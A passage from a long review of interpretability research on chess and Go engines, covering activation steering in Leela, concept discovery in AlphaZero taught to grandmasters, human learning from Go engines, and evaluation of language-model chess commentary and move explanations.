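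The best setting, at layer 13 with a strength of −0.5, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of solved puzzles in the general sample from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, and recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles outside that sample.

In the general sample, steering enabled the network to solve 519 new puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had solved before, about 1.5 per cent of its earlier successes. Puzzles favour steering because they often reward the bold moves it encourages. Steering might do much more harm in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail, but the study tested it only on puzzles.

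Several controls support the result. The researchers selected the strength on a random half of the sample and measured the effect on the other half, over 200 splits, to avoid tuning it to the test puzzles. They also tested 50 random directions in the same way, and these did substantially worse than the direction for the opponent's threats.

Another control tested whether steering simply favours captures, checks and sacrifices, since 98.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions begin with one. Directions for concepts more closely tied to such moves tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety concepts recovered clearly more than this correlation would predict, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, recovered only slightly more.

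These controls make it likely that caution contributes to the error, but they don't show how much. The best setting adds a vector half as long as the average activation, which may be far more than the network's usual shift towards caution. It also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in which the correct move had never ranked first at any layer, so in those cases steering did more than restore a move the network had favoured and then rejected. In the same sample, it solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, as one would expect if moves already favoured in the middle layers were easier to restore.

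Steering at an early layer further supports an override. A change at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles but barely changed the correct move's probability in the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in the move's log odds came from the final layer. If the change had worked by helping the network find better tactics, more of the gain would probably have appeared earlier.

Lin and colleagues gave a similar explanation, "defensive fixation", for why BT4 missed the mate in one, but only for that single position. The steering results cover thousands of puzzles, though Sandmann and colleagues don't identify which parts of the network produce the caution.

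### Luck, distortion and learned patterns

Some of the intermediate solutions could be lucky guesses. If 14 layers each picked one of 35 legal moves independently at random, at least one would pick the right move about a third of the time. Real layers depend on each other, which lowers this chance, but a general bias toward captures would raise it for puzzles solved by captures. The weak-network filter removes some obvious moves, and the experiment with the cut connections shows that many solutions at layer 13 are not just luck. A move that ranked first only briefly in an early layer is much weaker evidence that the network had solved the puzzle.

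The lens might also give a distorted reading, because the network never chooses a move with its later layers switched off. An intermediate policy may be an unfinished result that the later layers need to correct. The lens sets to zero the constants that the later rescalings add, but this choice seems to matter little. Keeping the constants changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly the same. The policies also play better chess in deeper layers, so the readings contain usable information about good moves. But they don't show that the network had decided on Qxf1+ at layer 12.

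A third question is whether the rejected solutions come from an algorithm. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues that apparent look-ahead could be the recognition of patterns that span several moves. If so, a forgotten puzzle would be a conflict between a learned pattern that favours the sacrifice and another that favours caution. The network would still have rejected a correct move, but we would learn less about algorithms from it.

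### Whether training or search corrects the error

A cautious policy might be sensible for an engine that also searches, since the search can find the rare sacrifice that works. Training might even reward this caution, because the policy learns to match the search's visit counts rather than to solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's self-play training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle.

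On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, and it visited that move most in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution. Measured by the policy's training loss, the reading from layer 13 was closer to the target than the final policy was in 77.5 per cent of cases.

The positions probably never occurred in training. The most likely explanation is that caution helps in most training positions and carries over to these, where it is wrong. This would also be consistent with the 600 points the last layer adds.

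To see what happens in play, the researchers ran the engine with its default settings and a limit on how many positions it could search. They also tested a version that took its policy from layer 13 and its value from the full network.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, normal engine | Forgotten puzzles, layer-13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer-13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
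| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

Each percentage is the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move. With one position searched, the engine plays the policy's first choice, so the normal engine fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. It solves more than half when it searches eight positions and nearly all when it searches 2,048, which is still far fewer than it would search in a serious game.

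Search succeeds because the network's evaluation is usually right once the sacrifice has been played. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search missed the solution, the network evaluated the position after the correct move as losing.

The layer-13 policy does better on forgotten puzzles at every limit, and its disadvantage on solved puzzles almost disappears after 32 positions. These results don't show that it is the better policy for the engine, because every puzzle in both sets has a decisive move. The last layer may matter more in ordinary positions.

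### When a true account doesn't explain the move

In the mate in two, cutting the look-ahead connection in layer 12 lowers the final probability of Qxf1+ from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the network represents the coming mate and that this makes the sacrifice more likely. But it doesn't explain why the network's first choice is the retreat Qc8. Explaining that choice would require showing what raised Qc8 above the sacrifice in the last two layers.

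The same account may also be relevant when the engine searches. With a prior of 5.8 per cent instead of 1.0 per cent, the search tries the sacrifice sooner, then visits it more often because the value after the move is high. If the engine plays Qxf1+, it does so partly because of the network's look-ahead and partly because the search overcame the policy's preference for a retreat.

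## Concepts new to human experts, and whether they can be taught

Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues find only concepts that people have already named. An agent that plays better than any human may also have learned ideas that no chess book describes.

Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that were new to human experts, without using human labels, and then to teach those concepts to four grandmasters. They described the work in a 2023 preprint and a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for concepts that motivate a plan of several moves, so they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

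### A concept as a direction in the activations

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant to that task. They represent a concept by a vector v with one weight for each activation in a layer of the network. As in a linear probe, the weighted sum v · z of the layer's activations z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The method therefore misses any concepts that AlphaZero encodes in another way.

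The method looks for the vector that minimises

Σ|vᵢ|, subject to a set of constraints

As with the sparse probes, minimising this sum pushes most weights to zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

The constraints depend on the kind of concept. A static concept, like the bishop pair, is visible in a single position. For a static concept, the researchers required v · z ≥ 0 for every position known to contain it. This needs labelled positions, so they used static concepts only to check the method on ideas that already have names.

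A dynamic concept shows itself over a sequence of moves, and AlphaZero's search takes the place of the labels. The search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones, with lower values or fewer visits. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases some concept, the concept should be more strongly present along that line than along the others:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j), for every ply t up to T and every inferior line j

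Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t plies of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) for those after t plies of the inferior line that branches off at step j. The last branching point comes five plies before the end, which leaves enough moves to compare. The inequality is reversed for a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece. The researchers ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the search may have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily.

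Suppose a layer had only three activations, and we compare the preferred line with one inferior line at two points.

| Ply | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −2, 0) |

The constraints as written allow a vector of zeros, so we also require the preferred line to lead by at least 1 at each ply. The smallest vector that does this is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a lead of exactly 1 at both plies. It gives the second and third activations zero weight because each separates the lines at only one ply.

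A real layer can have 16,384 activations, while a line of ten plies and five inferior lines give at most 50 constraints. With so many weights available, some vector will nearly always satisfy the constraints, so finding one is not evidence that AlphaZero had a single reason for its plan. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position, and most of their method filters these out.

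### Where AlphaZero's games differ from human games

Schut and colleagues began their search for concepts with positions from AlphaZero's own games. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. They kept the positions where the two policies disagreed on the best move, since these are likely to require something that AlphaZero learned late in training.

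To choose which layers to examine, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each layer's activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. They used 17,184 positions, more than any layer has activations, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
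|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last of the main part) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5 per cent more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3 per cent more in layer 23, so the researchers concentrated on those two layers. The input shows no such difference, so it is less likely that AlphaZero's games simply contain more varied positions.

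Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts and read the difference in rank as evidence of knowledge that humans lack. But both ranks come from AlphaZero's network, which may make finer distinctions among the kinds of positions it trained on, whether or not a grandmaster already knows those distinctions.

### Can another network learn the concept?

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to a weaker network. For each vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are other positions where the preferred line scores higher on the vector than an inferior line does. The test then has four steps:

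1. Go back through AlphaZero's training to the latest version that chooses the same move as the final network in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
2. Split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the earlier version, the student, to match the final network's policy on the training set.
4. Count how often the student and the final network prefer the same move on the test set.

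Other students, trained as a control on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less on the concept's test positions. In the published examples, the student was AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero does after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

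The control is important because a vector that merely tracks who is winning would satisfy the constraints almost everywhere, since preferred lines usually lead to better positions. The prototypes for such a vector would be much like random positions, so teaching them should give no special advantage.

However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. If the prototypes taught only one narrow idea, this advantage should largely disappear in positions that don't involve it. The prototypes may be more instructive in general, perhaps because the final network's preferences in them are clearer. The filter shows that a student can generalise from the prototypes to new ones, but not that it does so by learning one particular idea.

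### Is the concept missing from human games?

The second filter compares how well a concept can be rebuilt from the main directions in human games and in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error with k human directions) − (error with k AlphaZero directions)

The error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the closest vector that the k directions can produce. For example, if the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), k = 1 and the main human direction is (1, 0), the closest match is (0.6, 0) and the error is 0.64. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0, 1), its error is 0.36, and the novelty is the difference, 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

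A positive score means the concept fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games. The score doesn't measure what grandmasters know, because they may understand a plan but rarely reach positions that call for it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score because they found novelty hard to judge in words, since any description of a new idea has to use the names of old ones.

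### Qc1 instead of Rxh5

In a prototype position for one of these concepts, AlphaZero plays Qc1 and regroups to the queenside. Black's king is weakened on f8, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it, and taking on h5 would continue the attack. Regrouping is counterintuitive because it reduces this pressure and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare.

This position counts as a prototype only if the concept scores at least as high after Qc1 as after the first move of some inferior line, and the same holds at each later ply. A line beginning with Rxh5 could serve as the inferior line if the search rated it clearly lower. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

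Citing the vector's high score along the Qc1 line to explain the move would be circular, because the position was selected for having that score. Positions can also pass the selection by chance. This must happen much more often than the roughly one time in 1,000 expected if the ten comparisons were independent coin tosses, because successive positions in a line share nearly all their pieces.

Another concept has two published examples, and a grandmaster missed both in the first phase of the study. In one, the grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White stands better after a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

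In the other example, AlphaZero plays the queen to d2 and prepares to sacrifice the b-pawn, although White's king is behind it on b1. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained that Qd2 also protects f4 and keeps a black knight out of e4, but called the pawn advance "not natural".

Both plans make sense once someone has shown them, but it is harder to say what they have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that both use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They acknowledge that the shared idea may not be immediately clear, and their description would fit many good chess moves.

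To learn more about the concept, they drew a graph of how it relates to concepts with human names. The graph had a positive link from the concept to White's space, which they explained by the plan's tendency to gain space, and a negative link from space to the concept, which they explained by saying that space is easier to gain when one has little of it. Both explanations are reasonable, but the graph does little to confirm the interpretation, because a positive and a negative link can each be made to fit it.

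### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

All four participants hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players shared a concept.

1. The player solves a first set of puzzles without help.
2. The player sees the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player solves a second set of puzzles for the same concepts, again without help.

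Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting those in the first set twice. Puzzles were assigned to the first or second set at random. The players never learned which puzzles belonged to the same concept, and they received no explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
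| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 per cent, which doesn't match the scores.)

All four players improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and described one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They also found the positions very complicated. These comments from some of the best players in the world support the claim that the plans were surprising and worth studying.

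The scores are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. The average is right, since 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

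### What the players may have learned

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general.

After a dozen examples, a player could gain points just by distrusting the most natural move. The way the puzzles were selected makes this quite likely to help. The positions came from disagreements between two strong versions of AlphaZero, and the first filter kept only concepts on which some earlier version usually chose a different move, so the right answer would often not be the obvious move.

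Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas, and so should be less open to priming than weaker players. This is plausible, but the first grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in 12 attempts, then found five of 12. That player had plenty of room to adjust to what AlphaZero's answers were like, whatever their earlier habits.

A control group would help separate the two explanations. Other grandmasters could solve the same first and second sets but study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts in between. If they improved just as much, the gain would have little to do with the particular concepts. The researchers ran this kind of control on their student networks but not on people, probably because they had only four participants at this level and each required hours of work.

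Practice alone could also have raised the scores, since the players had worked through one set of unfamiliar puzzles before they saw the next. Splitting the puzzles at random kept the researchers from putting the easier ones last, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder by chance. No second player attempted the same concept with the sets in the opposite order, which would have balanced out such differences.

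A learner can also pick up which moves AlphaZero plays without learning why. The student networks' test measures only whether they have learned the moves, because their training rewards them only for matching the final network's policy. The grandmasters faced a stricter test. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues say that they marked a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This makes lucky guesses and imitation less likely explanations of the higher scores.

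But a player can give good reasons for each move without having learned an idea that connects them. One solution might work because it weakens a pawn and another because it opens a file. The players had no description of the concept, so their understanding of it could not be compared with one.

A better test could pair puzzles so that the same move is right in one and wrong in the other. For example, a player who understands the queen sacrifice should choose it when Black's pawn is on h6 and reject it when the pawn is still on h7. A player who has only learned that AlphaZero tends to play surprising sacrifices would choose it in both cases, losing as many points as they gained.

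Outside researchers could run such a study without access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters. They did not publish the grandmasters' individual answers, for privacy reasons, so nobody else can check how the researchers judged the reasoning.

### Whether the concept belongs to AlphaZero

A successful lesson also wouldn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concept, because a set of prototypes can teach people something useful even if the vector that selected them plays no part in AlphaZero's choice of moves. Similarly, students might learn a lot from a grandmaster's games that were selected because the decisive moves landed on dark squares. The games contain excellent chess, even though the grandmaster never thought about the colour of the squares.

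The vectors come from AlphaZero's own activations and separate lines that its search ranked higher from lines it ranked lower. Because the search results help define them, the vectors are more closely tied to AlphaZero than a probe for a human concept is, but the link is still a correlation. Showing that AlphaZero uses the concept would require changing its activations along the vector and checking whether it stops playing moves like Qc1.

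Schut and colleagues ran a test of this general kind by amplifying a concept in the activations, but they report it for concepts with human labels, not for those they taught to the grandmasters. The test supports their method of finding vectors, but the role of the new concepts in AlphaZero's play remains untested.

Schut and colleagues also assume that one concept explains each plan, though they note that a plan may combine several. Qc1 could result from a dozen considerations that grandmasters already know but weigh differently from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A grandmaster who learned to do the same would have learned something valuable, but it might not be a new concept so much as a better sense of when to use old ones.

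Later accounts tend to leave out these distinctions. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* cites the study as a case in which grandmasters applied strategic concepts extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. The grandmasters did find more of AlphaZero's moves, but the claim that they did so by applying the extracted concepts is an interpretation.

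### The rook's-pawn advance

Chess players learned from AlphaZero's games before anyone searched its activations for concepts. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed many of its ideas in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. The best known is the advance of a rook's pawn (the a- or h-pawn), which Schut and colleagues mention, citing the book.

This pattern is visible on the board, so a player can copy it without knowing anything about the network. If the advance became more common in human games after 2019, that would be some evidence of AlphaZero's influence, but it wouldn't show whether players knew when the advance was good. To test that, one would have to check whether players who had adopted the advance avoid it in positions where it fails, for instance because the centre is open and the pawn move wastes time. Even players who know when to advance the pawn may do so for different reasons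 than AlphaZero does, so their understanding is not evidence of what the agent computed.

### Better moves in Go since 2017

Go offers more data because engines changed how professionals train. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, in games from the last 300 years, human players' moves have increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match rate has risen steeply since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The article suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and then pass them on.

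*Computers and chess masters* summarises three studies of the same period. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until the release of a free engine in early 2017. The improvement after that exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

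Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to test whether the engines caused this rise or whether it had other causes, such as better training in general. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is good evidence that the engines caused much of the improvement, although military service might also have left players less time to study.

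In another study, from 2023, Shin and colleagues found that moves also became more novel, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* takes this to mean that engines enabled players to devise unexplored strategies. That is possible, but professionals could also raise both novelty and quality by memorising and playing engine moves that were new to the record of human games.

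Openings are especially easy to learn this way because the same positions recur. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues observed a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021. Memorised openings can't explain good moves in unfamiliar middlegames, so improvement there would be better evidence that players had learned something general.

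### More complex positions

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, look at whole positions, including those of the middlegame. They measure what they call tension, the degree to which the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They divide each position into groups of stones and contested zones, and use KataGo to predict who will end up owning each point. Then they add a stone at a random empty point and record how the predictions change. The link between two parts of the board is

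w = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δ₁Δ₂| · √(E₁E₂) / 19

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the predicted ownership of the two parts, averaged over several random stones. The link is strong if the changes tend to go together or in opposite directions, and weak if they are unrelated, because the products then largely cancel out. The first factor weakens the link as the distance d grows relative to L, a length that shrinks as the board fills up. E₁ and E₂ depend on the liberties of the groups and the size of the zones.

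The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. It is high when many parts are strongly linked at once. For example, it is 1 for two groups joined by a link of strength 1, and it rises to 2 when three groups are all linked to one another at that strength.

In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed fairly level until 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and settled at a higher level than before the rise. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that learning from AI drove this change. They argue that a general improvement in play should have lowered tension, because among human players it falls with skill, from beginners to the highest amateur ranks.

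The timing only partly fits their conclusion. The peak follows AlphaGo, but the rise began eight years earlier. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to the first Go programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone from around 2006. But no program beat a top professional until 2016, and it isn't clear what professionals would have learned from the much weaker programs before then. The study also has no comparison group like the Korean army players, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed.

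The study provides some evidence that players did not simply copy the engines' visible habits. Moves in computer tournaments land further from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often next to enemy stones than human moves do. Copying these habits should have made professionals' moves more like the engines', but modern professionals have moved slightly in the other direction on all three, so these habits probably don't explain the rise in tension. Players could still have memorised longer sequences that lead to tense positions, which statistics on single moves wouldn't reveal.

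Tension also describes the position as KataGo evaluates it, not the players' thinking. Two professionals can reach the same tense middlegame, one because she sees how the fights affect each other and the other because he followed an engine's opening and must now find his own moves. Cerioli and colleagues warn that learners may passively copy AI output without reasoning for themselves.

The data on mistakes suggest that human players have not fully mastered these positions. In balanced games, human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while tournament engines' error rates seem to stay low. Players may have adopted the engines' plans without understanding them, but the same pattern would be expected if they understood the plans well and couldn't calculate accurately enough to carry them out.

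## Explanations in words and in lines of play

Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters using AlphaZero's lines of play, without explanations in words. Most players learn from engines the same way. They enter a position, read the engine's best line and try to work out why it is good.

Like AlphaZero's line for Qc1, an engine's line shows what happens after a move but not what makes the outcome good. This hardly matters if the line ends in mate, and Press and Golubev exclude forced mates from their study because the mating line is already the explanation. But most lines end in an ordinary position that the engine rates as better for one side. If White ends up with more space, a better bishop and a pawn on h6, any of these could explain the advantage, or none of them, and the line would be the same in every case. A single line also covers only one opponent reply at each turn.

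### Turning lines into plans

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested whether players do better when a language model puts an engine's lines into words. For each puzzle, Stockfish 16 built a small tree of continuations, with its best move at each of the solver's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's. A language model wrote a plan from this tree. A solver then used the plan to play the puzzle, and Stockfish estimated the solver's chance of winning from the final position.

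The opponent could depart from the main line. At each turn, the researchers tried three replies and continued with the one the solver answered worst, so a plan that covered only the expected reply would do badly. The solvers in the main test were two OpenAI language models, which played 100 Lichess puzzles.

| What the solver received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
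| Names of the puzzle's concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Plan that o3 wrote from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| (Stockfish as the solver) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The names of concepts did not help the stronger solver, and they helped the weaker one less than a plan did. Plans worked almost as well as trees and stay much shorter as the number of variations grows.

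Thirty university students also solved puzzles from a chess manual, with either no description, the manual's own solution or a plan by o3.

| Description | Score on the main line | Score against the worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| From the manual | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| By o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of description helped. The best possible score was 0.722. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 conveys the main line well but other variations less well than the manual does. The scores fit this, but the gaps between the two kinds of text are small compared with the spread of the scores, so they may be due to chance.

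A plan can score as well on this test by giving instructions as by giving reasons. In the Ng6 puzzle, a plan to play the knight to g6 and then the rook to h4 would score well without mentioning the open file. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy, so that a player can find the intended moves. This is a weaker requirement than matching the process that produced the moves.

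### From move comments to concepts

DecodeChess, a commercial website, gives players reasons as well as moves. According to its *Answering Frequently Asked Questions*, the site runs Stockfish 12 and describes threats, plans, concepts and the function of each piece. Its page *Learn the WHY Behind Chess Moves* adds that the site tells players what was wrong with a mistake and what was good about a move the engine did not rank first. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it turns the engine's output into reasons.

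In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained a neural network to write chess commentary, using players' comments from the forum GameKnot. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) compares this network's comments with those of newer methods. For one queen move, Qd3, the 2018 network wrote only that Black moves the queen to a safe square, a kind of comment that is rarely wrong but also rarely useful.

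Their own method gives a language model concepts read from a chess network. It has four steps:

1. Use Stockfish 8 to score 200,000 positions for 21 concepts, such as space and each side's king safety. For each concept, keep the highest and lowest 5 per cent.
2. Train a linear probe for each concept on the last layer of a Leela network before its policy and value outputs.
3. For the move in question, compute every concept's score before and after the move, and rank the concepts by how much they changed.
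4. Give the top concepts to the language model GPT-4o, along with an engine's evaluation, and have it write the comment.

For example, if White's king safety falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while space rises from 1.5 to 1.6, king safety ranks first because it changed more, although space has the higher score. For Qd3, the top concepts included Black's passed pawns, and according to the comment, the queen supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3.

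Five players rated above 1500 on Chess.com judged comments on 50 moves from the forum's games. The table shows the average scores they gave, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correct | Relevant | Complete | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players on the forum | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| The 2018 network | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
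| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

The concepts made the comments more accurate and more informative, but some of the improvement may have come from the worked examples and the list of attacks on the board that the full method also supplies. The judges' error reports suggest this too. With the full method, the share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 28 to 20 per cent, and tactical misunderstandings fell from 40 to 26 per cent. Misunderstandings of long-term advantages, where concepts like space and king safety should help most, stayed about the same, at 26 and 28 per cent.

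The comments may not explain Leela's play, even though the concepts come from Leela's activations. People played the 50 moves, and Leela might have chosen others. Kim and colleagues also did not alter the activations to test whether Leela uses the concepts. They concede that Stockfish 8's formulas would measure the concepts more accurately than the probes do. If those formulas led to equally good comments, the comments would not depend on what Leela had learned.

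### Checking comments claim by claim

Human judges are slow, so Kim and colleagues also had a language model rate comments with the help of an engine's evaluation. Its ratings correlated with those of the human judges at 0.40 to 0.56, but they covered only relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a comment that this automatic judge scored at 4.9 out of 5 even though two of the comment's three main claims were false.

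Their alternative splits a comment into single claims, and a language model checks each one with chess programs that list attacks, play out moves or run Stockfish. One example is the comment that Qe4 centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. Only the first claim is true. The queen doesn't attack b4 from e4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

Hebbar and colleagues applied the method to comments on 325 moves. In GPT-5.4's comments, 22.0 per cent of the checkable details were false when it wrote without chess tools, and 9.2 per cent when it had them. The rate without tools ranged from 10.8 to 55.5 per cent across the six models. These figures leave out claims that a program can't check, including many about strategy.

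Access to an engine also affected how well the models detected bad moves, which matters because a model that can't detect a blunder will often justify it. On a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without tools and 97.6 with them.

Accurate comments did not always include the main ideas. For 125 of the moves, the researchers had lists of points drawn from expert annotations. GPT-5.4 covered about 44 per cent of these points with or without tools, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, covered 60.9 per cent. A comment can score lower for developing a different but equally sound idea. Still, the result for GPT-5.4 suggests that factual accuracy is only part of identifying the points that matter.

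### A true statement that explains nothing

Press and Golubev illustrate the difference with a position in which Stockfish prefers the pawn capture cxd4 to the queen capture Qxb5. On the boards they compare, Black has a pawn on d6 after cxd4 but not after Qxb5. "Black has a pawn on d6" is therefore true and distinguishes the two moves, but it doesn't explain why cxd4 is better.

To detect statements like this, the researchers treat an explanation as a contrast between two moves. The explanation should name a property, or motif, that tends to hold after the better move and not after the alternative. Each motif is a short program that takes a board and returns true or false, so they can run it on boards that weren't used to select it.

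With Stockfish 18 as the engine, Press and Golubev test whether a motif separates good outcomes from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning. The test has six steps:

1. Take a position from a master-level game where the best move gives an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and the alternative is at least 75 centipawns worse.
2. Let Stockfish continue from each of the two moves until the position is quiet, with no check or obvious tactic, and then branch into several lines.
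3. Collect 12 quiet boards that follow the best move and keep its advantage (positives), and 12 that follow the alternative (negatives).
4. Collect eight nearby negatives by following the best move's lines but replacing a later move with a weaker one that loses the advantage.
5. Show a language model four positives and four negatives, and obtain motifs that fit them.
6. Run the motifs on the other eight positives, the other eight negatives and the eight nearby negatives.

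A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies:

score = min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

Suppose the pawn is on d6 in all the positives and nearby negatives but in none of the other negatives. The table compares this motif with two others.

| Motif | Positives | Negatives | Nearby negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
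| A rule that always returns true | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| A more general motif | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |

The three accuracies for the pawn motif average 67 per cent, but the lowest one shows the problem. The nearby negatives share most of their moves with the positives, so the pawn is still on d6, but the advantage has gone.

### Building a collection of motifs

When the researchers simply asked language models for general motifs, the models mostly gave details of the boards they were shown. One motif from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. This pattern was also present in every nearby negative example, and the motif scored zero.

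Press and Golubev therefore had each model build a collection of motifs before it explained any moves. They call the method BinProp. It uses 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as clearly better for the side to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly worse. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif, and a program measures the gap:

Δ = share of winning positions where the motif holds − share of losing positions where it holds

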